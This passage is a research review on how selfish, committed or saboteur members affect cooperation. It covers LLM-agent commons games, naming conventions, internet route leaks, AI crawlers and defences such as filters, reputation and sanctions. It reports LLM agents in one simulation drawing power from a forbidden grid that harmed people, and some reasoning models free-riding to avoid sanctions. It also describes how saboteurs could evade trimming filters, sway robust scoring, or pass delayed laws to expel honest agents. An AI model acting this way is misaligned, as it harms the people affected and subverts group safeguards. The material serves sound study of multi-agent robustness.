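*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied only uniform groups, in which four copies of one model played households that drew on a shared energy reserve for 24 rounds. Each household had instructions to keep its own electricity running. The households could not communicate, but they could save energy, contribute their daytime surplus or ask for less.

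Together the households needed 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per round from the reserve. When the reserve could renew by at least that much, all three models preserved it. When renewal peaked at 10 kWh, all three drew it down, and when it peaked at 9.17 kWh, the reserve was practically empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs. Most of the resulting power shortages came in the second half of the game and affected the households that had caused them.

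The researchers calculated that, in every condition, a central planner could have prevented the reserve from collapsing, and so could purely selfish households that gave enough weight to their own future supply. The models behaved more like selfish households that undervalued later rounds. More reasoning effort greatly reduced the problem for Gemini but did not help GPT or Grok.

Had one of the four households been a planted defector, it would have looked responsible for a collapse that would have happened anyway.

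Knowing which agent defected first is not enough to show which agent caused a collapse. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) describes a simulation in which agents shared a battery and could also take power from a forbidden grid, though doing so harmed people. When the battery was small, one agent turned to the grid early without being told to, and the others soon followed. They may have been copying it, but all the agents were running out of power, so the others might have done the same anyway.

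Too much restraint can also be a problem. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compared groups that were all altruistic, all selfish or half and half, but did not test groups with a small minority of either type. When the resource was plentiful, smaller models often survived longer with selfish instructions, because altruistic agents sometimes harvested too little to stay alive.

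### Selfish strategies in groups of up to 256

All these groups had at most six members. Willis and colleagues tested groups of up to 256 by asking each model to write strategies and turn them into short programs, which then played without further calls to the model. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies for every game under "collective" instructions and 512 under "selfish" ones. The team then varied the number of selfish members, testing every possible mix of the two types in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. Most of the strategies reacted to what others did, and the selfish ones sometimes cooperated, so the selfish members were not stubborn defectors.

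In the public goods game, the welfare of groups using Claude's or GPT's strategies fell steeply only when the share of players with collective strategies was down to around 40%. This is probably because many of the collective strategies kept contributing as long as about a third of the other players did. Welfare in Gemini's groups fell more gradually and stayed reasonably high even when every member had selfish instructions, because Gemini's selfish strategies cooperated more often.

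In the threshold game, where half the players have to contribute, groups did best when about half the strategies were collective. Additional collective members mostly wasted their contributions. Claude's groups did well with a collective share of only about 40%, while GPT's needed about 45% and Gemini's about 50%. Once selfish members were in the majority, welfare fell faster in larger groups.

In the common-pool game, the size of the group sometimes mattered more than the proportion of selfish agents. In groups of four, Gemini's strategies did well with every mix of selfish and collective strategies, but in groups of 64 they achieved only half the possible welfare even when every agent used a collective strategy. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies preserved the resource at every group size, but groups with a selfish majority did worse as they grew.

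A small share of selfish users therefore did not usually cause a collapse. The danger was greater when users could copy one another. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with a model and either collective or selfish instructions. Users repeatedly compared their earnings with those of another user picked at random, and were more likely to copy that user's choice if it had earned more. The table shows the results after 2,000 rounds of copying, with welfare measured from 0% (the worst possible outcome) to 100% (the best).

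| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Threshold | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Selfish strategies took over in the large groups because they earned higher payoffs than the strategies around them. In the public goods game, a player who withholds one unit gains half a unit in a group of four and 0.97 units in a group of 64. Small groups also vary more in their makeup, so some groups of four consist entirely of collective users by chance, and their high payoffs attract imitators. Random groups of 64 nearly all contain a similar mix, so a collective user has little chance of being in an unusually cooperative one.

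Huynh and colleagues also simulated imitation, and their results at first seem to show the opposite. When the whole population was a single group of six, imitation favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed the least. With a 90% risk of catastrophe, the resulting groups reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for groups of randomly chosen models. In a population of 30, imitation favoured the reliable Gemini model at moderate and high risk. But this larger population still played in groups of six, so users could copy agents from more successful groups, as they could in the groups of four that Willis and colleagues simulated. Cooperation seems to need small groups within a larger population, so that users can see that cooperative groups do better.

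These simulations show the outcomes that imitation tends to produce, but not how quickly real users would reach them. The results of Willis and colleagues also varied with the strength of the pressure to copy high earners, although larger groups remained riskier. Their agents could not talk to or recognise one another.

### Minorities that overturn a convention

Stubborn agents pose a different threat when a group only needs to agree on a convention. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested this with groups of 24 copies of one model. Random pairs tried to name the same letter, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each agent saw only its own last few games and did not know it belonged to a larger group. All four models settled on shared letters, most within about 15 rounds.

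The researchers then took groups that had fully settled on one of two letters and planted agents that always used the other. The share of planted agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. In Centola's experiments with people, it was about 25%. The 2% result came from a group of 48, so one planted agent was enough. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned one letter without any planted agents.

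Neither letter was better than the other, and a Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose Q and M almost equally often. The imbalance appeared only once the agents had a history. After one particular pair of failed matches, the agent chose M 85% of the time, but after the same two failures with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Small differences like this build up as agents meet, so testing a single agent with no history would miss them.

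Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied these differences more fully in *Indirect tipping*. Using four small open models and eight words for emotions, they calculated how large a committed minority each word would need to displace each of the others in a very large population. Simulations with the models matched the calculations. For one pair of words, committed agents making up 3% of the population could replace one word with the other, but the reverse change took more than 63%. For another pair, the figures were 21% and 29%.

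The agents remembered three games. In the earlier calculation, a minority of 11% was enough to convert people who remembered three partners and followed the majority, whichever name they were using. The range is much wider for language models because they respond unevenly to particular words. A group of language-model agents therefore has no single critical mass, even when the model, memory and payoffs stay the same.

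A completed change of convention need not do lasting harm, but for some pairs of words, the Llama groups never completed the change. Even the smallest committed minority broke the old convention, yet no minority of any size could establish the new one. This left the group without a stable convention, and paired agents kept failing to match.

Flint and colleagues also found that a convention can resist a direct challenge but still be vulnerable to an indirect one. Sometimes a smaller minority could move the group to a third convention first, and from there to the one the minority wanted. Fewer than 10% of routes with one intermediate step reduced the total commitment needed, but because some did, testing a convention against one rival cannot show that it is secure. Even an additional option that nobody promoted could make a convention easier or harder to overturn.

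The exact thresholds probably depend on details of the set-up. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar naming game with open models and found that agents agreed quickly partly because they all saw the names in the same order. When each agent saw a different order, agreement took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long for seven of eight models and became unreliable for the eighth. Flint Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled the names, so their results do not have this flaw. But other trivial changes also mattered. In one model, presenting an agent's character description as a table instead of a sentence stopped conventions from forming. In another, listing two actions in the opposite order reduced cooperation by 58 percentage points.

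The convention experiments also used copies of a single model that met at random and exchanged only a word. A planted agent never had to explain its choice, and its partners could not ask why it refused to change or warn others about it. In a population of different models, agents might not share the same uneven responses, so a minority that easily converts copies of one model could have less effect.

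## Records from deployed systems

Evidence from deployed systems comes mostly from accounts that engineers write after something has gone wrong. These accounts lack a controlled comparison, because nobody outside the laboratory adds a bad member to a group and then reruns the same group without it. Detailed accounts exist for two kinds of system: those that route traffic between networks, and small web servers overloaded by crawlers, which are programs that download pages automatically.

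### How one wrong route spreads

The internet is made up of separate networks. McDaniel, Smith and Schuchard (2020), in *Flexsealing BGP Against Route Leaks*, put their number at about 69,000. No central authority tells them where to send traffic, so they tell each other, using a common set of rules called the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP):

1. A network announces to its neighbours that it can deliver traffic to a certain block of addresses.
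2. Each neighbour compares this route with any others it has for the same block and picks one. Business arrangements count first, then qualities such as the length of the path.
3. The neighbour adds its own identifying number to the path and may pass the route on.

When announced address blocks overlap, routers use the smallest block that contains the destination. If one network announces 1,024 addresses and another announces 256 of them, every router that has accepted both routes sends traffic for those 256 to the second network.

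Networks buy access to the rest of the internet from providers, and exchange traffic with "peers", usually without payment. By commercial convention, a network may announce its customers' routes to everyone, but it should pass on routes from a provider or peer only to its customers. Breaking this convention is one form of route leak, and it can draw in far more traffic than the leaking network can carry. BGP by itself does not enforce the convention, and distant networks usually can't detect a breach because they don't know who pays whom.

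Routing is therefore more like the tree-building task that Dubois and colleagues analysed than like colouring with spare colours. No method for the tree-building task can guarantee a fixed containment radius.

### Two diversions and a slip

On 24 February 2008, Pakistan tried to block YouTube and instead diverted YouTube traffic from around the world. *YouTube Hijacking*, by the regional internet address registry RIPE NCC, reconstructs the event from the registry's archive of routing announcements. At 18:47 UTC, Pakistan Telecom announced a block of 256 addresses that included all three used by youtube.com. YouTube was announcing only a larger block of 1,024, and routers prefer the route for the smaller block, so networks that accepted the false route used it. One of Pakistan Telecom's providers, PCCW Global, passed the route on, and within two minutes it had reached its widest spread recorded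 in the archive.

YouTube responded after 80 minutes by announcing the same 256 addresses, but some networks still preferred the path to Pakistan. Eleven minutes later it announced the two halves of the block separately. Every router that received these routes chose them over the false one, but they did not spread as widely. The diversion ended at 21:01, when PCCW Global withdrew all the routes that originated with Pakistan Telecom. The archive records announcements rather than traffic, so RIPE NCC could not say how many sites had lost their connection to YouTube.

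A routing leak on 24 June 2019 required mistakes by three networks in a row. Cloudflare's *How Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts of the Internet* describes how the company, which delivers websites for others, lost about 15% of its traffic at the worst point. DQE Communications, an internet provider in Pennsylvania, ran software that split address blocks into smaller ones to steer traffic inside its own network. It leaked these routes to a customer, Allegheny Technologies, which passed them to its other provider, Verizon. Verizon then announced them to the rest of the internet, and traffic for Cloudflare, Amazon and others went to networks that could not carry it.

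Levy (2019), in *The deep-dive into how Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts*, dates the leak from 10:34 to 12:39 UTC and cites a count of about 2,400 affected networks, or roughly one in 30. According to Cloudflare, Verizon could have stopped it with any of three checks:

- a cap on the number of routes it would accept from a customer
- a comparison with public registries, where the list for DQE and its customers did not include Cloudflare
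- a check against signed records, in which Cloudflare had ruled out blocks that small

Three other very large networks, Telia, NTT and AT&T, kept the leak out with a simple filter. The largest networks, known as tier 1, all connect directly to one another, so none of them should offer a route that runs through another. These three networks reject any such route. AT&T's traffic looked normal that day.

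Cloudflare, which was harmed by the leak, blamed Verizon's missing filters on "sloppiness or laziness". This was a guess, since Verizon had not replied when Cloudflare published its account, but the archived paths show that the leaked routes passed through Verizon. In both incidents a smaller network made the original error and a large, well-connected one spread it. The linear teams that Huang and colleagues tested were fragile for a similar reason, because each agent built on whatever the previous one sent.

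*Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (Herdes and Strickx, 2026) describes how Cloudflare, a careful network, caused a leak itself. An automated change removed a list of addresses from a rule on one router in Miami. Without the list, the rule applied to every internal route, and the router announced them all to outside networks. For instance, it announced a path to Meta to one of Cloudflare's providers. Traffic unrelated to Cloudflare arrived in Miami, where the router's firewall discarded up to 12 gigabits of it per second. Cloudflare undid the change after 25 minutes. The earlier incidents lasted over two hours, partly because the victims depended on other networks to withdraw the routes. In 2019, for example, Cloudflare's engineers had to track down someone at DQE by phone.

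### How often a leak spreads

People rarely write post-mortems about route leaks that neighbouring networks ignored, so post-mortems can't be used to estimate how often one bad route causes wide disruption. Routing is unusual in that monitors can also count many of the small failures. Qrator Labs, which sells protection against network attacks, reports in *Q2 2026 DDoS, bad bots, and BGP incidents* (2026) that an average of 1,996 networks leaked routes each month from April to June 2026. Only seven leaks that quarter met its criteria for "global", which cover the number of networks and address blocks affected and how far the routes spread. Since each leaking network leaked at least once a month, at most about one leak in 850 was global.

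The ratio is rough. A leak that stays local can still cut off the people near it, and global leaks are few enough that the quarterly count fluctuates. Qrator Labs' *Q2 2025 DDoS, bots and BGP incidents statistics and overview* counted ten a year earlier. Monitors also have to infer which networks are customers and which are peers. *BGP Role model*, by Herdes, Xygkou and Zhang, calls this a problem that has been hard for over two decades, so some apparent leaks may be arrangements that both sides agreed to. Still, it is fairly clear that networks misbehave all the time and that the system absorbs nearly all of it.

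### Remedies for leaks

The most widespread remedy is a signed record of which network may announce a block of addresses and how finely it may divide the block. McDaniel and colleagues cite an estimate that valid records covered about 20% of address blocks in 2020. By July 2026, Qrator Labs put coverage at 66% for the older type of internet address and 73% for the newer type. In a hijack, a network announces addresses that belong to someone else. The number of networks involved in hijacks was 30% lower in the second quarter of 2026 than the 2025 average, and Qrator Labs thinks the records are the likely reason. The number of leaking networks has barely changed. The records don't catch most leaks, because the route still ends at the rightful owner and so matches the record. The 2019 leak was an exception because its blocks were smaller than the record allowed.

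Adoption was slow because networks faced a coordination problem like the stag hunt. As McDaniel and colleagues explain, publishing a record achieves nothing until other networks check it, and they have nothing to check until records are published.

Filters like those that protected AT&T avoid this problem because a network can use them without others doing the same. A related filter rejects any route from a customer that passes through a tier 1 network, because a customer should not be carrying traffic for a network that large. McDaniel and colleagues simulated over 6,000 leaks of routes through tier 1 networks. If all of the roughly 600 large providers used this filter, in addition to the filters that tier 1 networks already had, about 80% of the leaks would not spread at all. Those providers make up less than 1% of networks. This suggests that a few well-placed members can do much to protect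 the rest, though the result comes from a simulation and covers only leaks that involve tier 1 networks.

A newer remedy builds the commercial convention into BGP. Two neighbours declare their relationship when they connect, and the connection fails if their declarations conflict. A route is marked "only to customers" the first time it goes to a customer or a peer. If a marked route later arrives from a customer, the receiving router rejects it as a leak. Either the leaking network or its provider can stop the leak this way.

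Few networks mark their routes yet. Over three months in 2026, Herdes and colleagues found that 67 of Cloudflare's thousands of neighbouring networks sent it marked routes. They also announced marked test routes and found that the mark had disappeared from 33% of the paths for older addresses and 17% for newer ones. Two tier 1 networks, GTT and Arelion, appeared in more than 90% of those paths.

Arelion and GTT both removed the mark as a precaution, after past incidents in which routers had mishandled faulty labels of this kind. This precaution against one kind of faulty neighbour disabled a defence against another. Arelion, which had filtered out the 2019 leak under its former name, Telia, began to preserve the mark soon after Cloudflare contacted it. GTT was still removing the mark in August 2026.

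### Crawlers on small code-hosting sites

A web server is a shared resource that recovers as soon as the load drops. Its owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away from certain pages, but crawlers can ignore the request.

SourceHut, a small company that hosts software projects, reported in its public log that crawlers collecting training data for language models disrupted its service from 23 January to 6 February and again from 17 to 24 March (SourceHut, 2025). The March notice lists 168 hours of "downtime", but that is how long the notice stayed open. Only the web pages were affected, and programmers could still upload and download code throughout. The founder, DeVault (2025), describes dozens of brief outages a week in *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face* and says that fighting the crawlers took between 20% and 100% of his working time.

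SourceHut ended the March disruption with Anubis, a program that makes a visitor's browser solve a small puzzle before showing a page. In December, however, SourceHut's *git.sr.ht disrupted by LLM crawler botnets* (2025) reported that crawlers were getting past its usual defences. This happened again in June 2026, when SourceHut switched off many of its pages to keep the rest running (SourceHut, 2026).

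Ordinary users were also harmed. SourceHut blocked whole cloud providers, including Google and Microsoft, and asked legitimate customers there to apply for an exemption. Other operators gave up running their own servers. *Thank you, AI* (2026) describes a developer's decision to rely on copies at large hosting companies instead of rebuilding a private code server.

### A few crawlers or many

Some overloads came from very few sources. Read the Docs' *AI crawlers need to be more respectful* (2024), from a site that hosts software manuals, reports that crawlers repeatedly downloaded the same large files, and that one of them took 73 terabytes in a month, which cost the site over $5,000. In jade.ellis.link's *Actually stopping AI scrapers from taking down my server* (2025), the operator of a small code server traced the load to what seemed to be two blocks of addresses in the network of the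 Chinese company Alibaba. Each block holds 65,536 addresses, so a count of addresses would have suggested many separate sources. The operator also noticed that Google's crawler obeyed robots.txt.

The sources were much harder to identify at SourceHut. DeVault saw requests from tens of thousands of addresses, mostly home connections, and no address made more than one request in any period he measured. Corbet, the editor of the Linux news site LWN, counted 1.3 million addresses within a couple of hours. If each sent only one request, that is about 180 requests a second, and a limit on requests per address would not have stopped any of them.

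Those addresses could belong to one company or to hundreds. In later notices, SourceHut blames a "botnet", a set of machines under common control. That would point to a single operator, but the notices don't explain how SourceHut knew. EFF, a digital rights group, sees many bots doing the same job at the same time and proposes that AI companies get their data from shared suppliers. Both could be true of different attacks. The purpose can be uncertain too. In a reply to Corbet, someone reported up to 3.7 million requests an hour at another site. They had first suspected AI crawlers, but now thought it looked more like a deliberate attack.

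This uncertainty puts site owners in much the same position as the players in Sugaya and Wolitzky's anonymous groups. They can't punish a defector they can't identify, and a crawler that behaves well gains little if its rivals behave badly. The uncertainty also makes it impossible to say what share of crawlers causes the harm. Sites that cope seldom publish a notice, although Corbet mentioned that LWN's server was holding up reasonably well.

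### Language-model agents in the wild

Willis and colleagues say that AI systems are already degrading shared resources, and give SourceHut as their example. They describe crawlers that accidentally took sites down while competing for training data. SourceHut's own records support the claim that crawlers overloaded it, but don't establish that the crawlers were competing with each other. DeVault thought they were adapting "maliciously" to avoid his defences, so the disagreement is over whether they were free riders or Byzantine agents, in the terms used earlier.

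The case is also weak evidence about language-model agents. A crawler that gathers text for training a model need not use a model to decide what to do, and none of these operators reports a crawler that did. The crawlers harmed a server and its human users, not a group of agents trying to coordinate. The case most resembles Anthropic's job-queue test, in which many similar programs overwhelmed a shared service, so it provides little evidence about whether one deviant agent can derail a group of well-behaved ones.

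## Design responses and how well they work

A designer can change what agents hear, what they gain by cooperating, whom they deal with, or who else is in the group. Researchers have tested remedies that change what agents hear, such as filters and inspectors, against saboteurs they planted in the group. They have tested most of the others only in groups whose ordinary members tended to be selfish. Those tests show whether a remedy can stop a general decline in cooperation, but they are weaker evidence that it works against a few determined saboteurs.

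### Filtering what agents hear

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* tests a trimming filter on language models. Fifteen honest copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, had to agree on one whole number from 0 to 50, and every agent could send proposals to every other. In each round a program removed the *f* highest and *f* lowest proposals, and the model saw only the rest before choosing its next number. The saboteurs had instructions to pull the honest agents apart, some towards 0 and others towards 50.

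The table shows how often the honest agents ended on the same number in ten runs per setting. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is.

| Temperature | 2 saboteurs, no filter | 2 saboteurs, filter | 4 saboteurs, no filter | 4 saboteurs, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

The jump from 10% to 100% at the middle temperature exaggerates the benefit. Other unfiltered runs with two saboteurs at that temperature, some of them longer, succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time. Including the runs in the table, 17 of 50 unfiltered runs succeeded. The filter still did far better, succeeding in all 20 runs.

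The filter also worked when the designer overestimated the number of saboteurs. With *f* set to 6, the honest agents agreed in all 30 runs, whether they faced four saboteurs, two or none. With none, the filter discarded 12 of the 15 honest numbers, but the groups still agreed in all ten runs, compared with six out of ten without it. Part of the benefit may therefore be unrelated to sabotage, because trimming leaves everyone with the same short list of similar numbers, which is easier to agree on. The paper's experiments did not include an underestimate, which is the more dangerous mistake.

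These saboteurs were also easy to filter out. They didn't know about the filter, they sent the same number to everyone, and they proposed extreme numbers, which trimming removes. This explains why the filter kept working with more than seven saboteurs, the most that the 3B + 1 condition allows alongside 15 honest agents. According to the paper, a saboteur proposing moderate numbers could evade the filter. Agents that average by a fixed rule would still agree, but language models follow no such rule, so they aren't guaranteed to agree.

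The filter added little on a second network, in which some pairs of agents had no link. Groups there usually agreed without it when they faced four or fewer saboteurs, the most for which theory guarantees that trimming can work on that network. The paper suggests that the network's many links already protected the group. That explanation fits poorly with the first experiment, where every pair of agents was linked and unfiltered groups often failed. Small models may cope better with a short list of proposals than with a long one, but nobody has tested this.

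Trimming works only on answers that can be put in order, such as numbers. For other kinds of answer, *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) proposes scoring. Several worker models answer a question independently, and several evaluator models score every answer on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts. The system combines the evaluators' scores using the geometric median, which is the set of scores with the smallest total distance from all the evaluators' scores, so a few absurd evaluations barely change it. The system then selects the answer with the highest combined score.

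The scheme has no leader for a saboteur to capture and, unlike the repair that Huang and colleagues tested, no single inspector whose failure would corrupt everything. Jo and Park report that it answered 71 of 100 difficult exam questions correctly, compared with 64 and 50 for two schemes in which agents vote on a leader's answer. They did not run the voting schemes but assumed that the leader always offered the worst answer that could still win enough votes, so the comparison shows the most that scoring could gain. Some evaluators were also much stronger models than the workers, and the test did not measure how well one evaluator would have done answering the questions itself.

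The sabotage test used a single question. Eight honest evaluators scored answers alongside a growing number of bad ones, which gave full marks to a saboteur's answer and zero to every other answer. The system chose a correct answer with up to six bad evaluators but chose the saboteur's with seven, even though honest evaluators were still in the majority.

The published marks suggest that a simpler rule would have chosen a correct answer. If the system had added up each evaluator's marks and taken the median total for each answer, the two best answers, both correct, would have scored 66 and the saboteur's 39. The geometric median probably failed because the seven bad mark sheets were identical, while the honest evaluators disagreed with one another across the five criteria.

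The scheme's evaluators took about 221 seconds to reach a decision however many agents were bad, whereas the leader-based schemes took longer with each additional bad leader. The comparison assumed the worst case for the leader-based schemes, in which the bad leaders come one after another. The scheme's main drawback is the number of model calls it needs, since every worker answers every question and every evaluator marks every answer.

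### Giving agents a reason to cooperate

Filters can't help when agents understand the situation and gain by defecting. Reputation changes what they gain, because a defector may lose future partners. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* with 20 agents running GPT-4o mini. Some had instructions to favour the group, and others to favour themselves. After each meeting, an agent wrote a short assessment of its partner, scored the partner from −1 to 1, decided whether to gossip about it, and chose whether to keep the link for future meetings.

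The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme, and invested money with partners who could break their promises about sharing the proceeds. The table gives the share of cooperative choices in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
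| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputation made a very large difference, and gossip added only two to four percentage points more. About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving game was positive, so it did little to expose defectors. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of knowing a partner's record from the effect of being able to drop that partner, because no version combined reputations with fixed links. Ren and colleagues also included no saboteurs. A Byzantine agent could cooperate until it had a good reputation and then exploit it, or spread false gossip about its rivals.

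Sanctions are a more direct incentive. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), seven copies of one model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent joined either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group without that power. It then chose how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. A separate allowance of 20 tokens paid for sanctions. An agent could spend one token to give another member one token or take away three.

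An agent would earn 40 tokens a round if nobody contributed or punished, and 52 if everybody contributed everything and nobody punished. In the table, free riding means contributing five tokens or fewer. The last four rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and o3-mini appears at two levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Average contribution | Free riding | Chose the group with sanctions | Tokens earned per round |
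|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 37.0 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 39.8 |

Sanctions do little if the least cooperative agents can avoid them. The o1-mini agents often joined the group without sanctions, and some explained that contributing nothing there would maximise their own payoff. However, the reasoning models varied widely, and the results for o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini come from one run each. All of these models date from early 2025 or before.

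Punishment can also lose more tokens than it gains. Each punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. The high-effort o3-mini agents contributed enough that they would have earned about 47.5 tokens each per round, but punishment reduced this to 37, less than if nobody had contributed or punished. GPT-4o agents contributed less than Llama agents but earned more, because they never punished anyone.

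Every model rewarded more often than it punished, while people in the 2006 experiment on which the game was based did the opposite. This could be a weakness in larger groups, where Sugaya and Wolitzky found that fines can sustain cooperation but rewards can't. The experiment does not show how much the sanctions themselves achieved, because no run removed the option to sanction. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also didn't add a free rider to a group of cooperative models, so it isn't known whether the others would have paid to punish one.

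### Letting agents make their own rules

The successful communities Ostrom studied often made their own rules, and two studies let language models do the same. In the simulated fishery of *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, agents proposed harvesting rules in plain language and voted for one in each round. They could also give up some of their own resources to punish others, and could see which agents were doing well and imitate them. A run ended after 50 rounds, or earlier if the stock collapsed or an agent starved.

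The researchers then removed the vote, the chance to imitate, or both. Groups with neither lasted 16 rounds on average, groups that could only imitate lasted 18, and groups that could only vote lasted 27. Among groups that began with selfish instructions, voting alone sometimes worked better than voting and imitation together. This fits the simulations by Willis and colleagues, in which copying high earners spread selfish strategies. The benefit of voting depended on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups lasted only 17 rounds, while groups of the other two models tested averaged 32. Voting takes only two model calls per agent per round and no long discussion.

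In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), the rules were binding. Five agents shared a version of the GovSim lake, and each needed seven fish a month to survive. They wrote laws as short computer programs, which could limit catches, move fish between accounts or expel a member. A checker tested each proposal and showed the voters a preview of its effects. A law took effect if a majority voted for it.

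When the lake had plenty of fish, groups with lawmaking got through all 12 months without anyone starving in 30 of 40 runs, compared with 21 of 40 without it. The evidence for this improvement is suggestive, with a P value of 0.035 that rose to 0.21 after correction for the study's six comparisons. When the lake could feed only four of the five agents, lawmaking hardly helped, with one success in 40 runs compared with none without it. Giving the group a reserve of 100 fish raised that to 11 in 40, mostly because agents passed laws to share it out. Letting the models reason for longer also produced 11 successes, all of which involved expelling members.

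Agents seldom voted to expel anyone. Laws whose preview named a victim made up 17% of proposals, but only 1.6% of them passed, compared with 35% of proposed catch limits. These votes are only indirect evidence of how a group would treat a saboteur, because the agents facing expulsion were not necessarily guilty of anything. In a separate test, support for expelling another agent fell by 28 percentage points when the instructions required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning for removal. The law in that test met none of these conditions. Agents might expel a proven offender more readily, but Rehm did not deliberately include one.

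A saboteur could also use lawmaking to try to expel honest members, through a law that takes effect later. Rehm took one law from an earlier game and changed when it would expel someone. Voters approved it 8% of the time when the preview named the victim, but 55% when the removal would happen only in a later round and the preview showed no effect. Two thirds of them mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most had noticed it. Previews that look several rounds ahead would make this harder, although voters still approved the law 33% of the time when the ballot named the future victim.

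### Changing who deals with whom

A group can also isolate defectors without expelling them if its members can choose their partners. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, used bots to encourage this. Sixteen people played a public goods game with their neighbours for 30 rounds. A player who cooperated paid five cents per neighbour, and each neighbour received ten. After each round, the software randomly gave a few people the chance to form or cut a link.

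In most sessions with bots, every person also had a link to one bot. The bot always cooperated and offered its neighbour an extra chance to change links. The table shows the share of people who cooperated in the first and last rounds, averaged over eight sessions.

| Bots' offers | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65% | 36% |
| Form a link with a cooperator | 70% | 32% |
| Form or cut a link at random | 67% | 68% |
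| Cut a link with a defector | 60% | 79% |

Random offers alone stopped the usual decline in cooperation, so part of the benefit came from having more chances to change partners. Offers to cut links with defectors raised cooperation above its starting level (P = 0.020). Offers to form links with cooperators failed, apparently because they gave defectors more people to exploit. The offers to cut links still worked when people knew which neighbours were bots.

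A single bot with five links also raised cooperation in a group of 16. It suggested cutting links with defectors first, and suggested new links only to people whose neighbours all cooperated. As cooperation spread, more than half of its suggestions were for new links, though suggesting new links had failed when bots did it from the start.

Cutting links deprives people of partners with whom they could have created value. In the sessions with offers to cut, people had fewer links at first, but by the last round they had about as many as people in the sessions without bots.

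The defectors in these sessions were ordinary players, many of whom began to cooperate once their neighbours did. A planted defector would keep defecting regardless, so cutting links could at best isolate it. The bots also judged people only by their latest choice, so a saboteur could defect in most rounds and still look like a cooperator whenever it had just cooperated.

### Adding steadfast cooperators

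Planting a few agents who always cooperate might help sustain cooperation in a group, but results are mixed. Suri and Watts found that planted cooperators raised their neighbours' contributions. However, in other sessions of the 2020 experiment, Shirado and Christakis used bots that always cooperated but offered no link changes, and cooperation declined much as it did without bots. Each person had about the same share of planted neighbours in both experiments. Players in Suri and Watts's experiment could contribute any part of their points, which makes a small response easier to see than a choice between cooperating fully and not at all. Eight sessions may also be too few to detect a modest effect.

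The most hopeful evidence comes from cooperators whom the experimenters did not plant. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) followed 94 people over 20 weekdays. Each person played up to 400 ten-round games, each with a new anonymous partner. Players defected earlier and earlier in their games for about a week, and then this trend stopped. The researchers identified 36 players (38%) who kept cooperating until their partner defected. These players earned less than the others every day from the second day on.

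Mao and colleagues' model of how players learn predicts that a large enough minority of such people can stop the decline permanently, because selfish players then gain by cooperating for most of each game. The experiment did not vary the number of such people, so it can't show how many a group needs. If the required share is anywhere near 38%, a few helpers would be far from enough.

One player in the experiment defected in every round for all 20 days, yet cooperation survived. Ellison's warning about a single "crazy" player applies only if people punish new partners for what earlier partners did. Most players in this experiment began each new game by cooperating, whatever had happened in the last one.

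In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) built a similar test for language models. Each of five copies of one model repeatedly played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with every other copy. In some groups, two of the five had instructions to keep cooperating, forgive occasional defections and retaliate only briefly. The table shows how much more or less the other three cooperated than agents in groups with no steadfast cooperators. It also gives the results of a separate test comparing how often each model cooperated with a generous partner and with an exploitative one.

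| Model | Change with two steadfast cooperators | Extra cooperation with a generous partner |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +14 points | +53 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | +12 points | +33 points |
| Olmo 3 7B | +1 point | +2 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | −9 points | +7 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −12 points | −12 points |

The first three are reasoning models and the last two are not, but the last column may better explain the results. Steadfast cooperators helped most where the model already treated generous partners better than exploitative ones, because their generosity has no effect on a model that doesn't return it. Five small models are too few to settle this.

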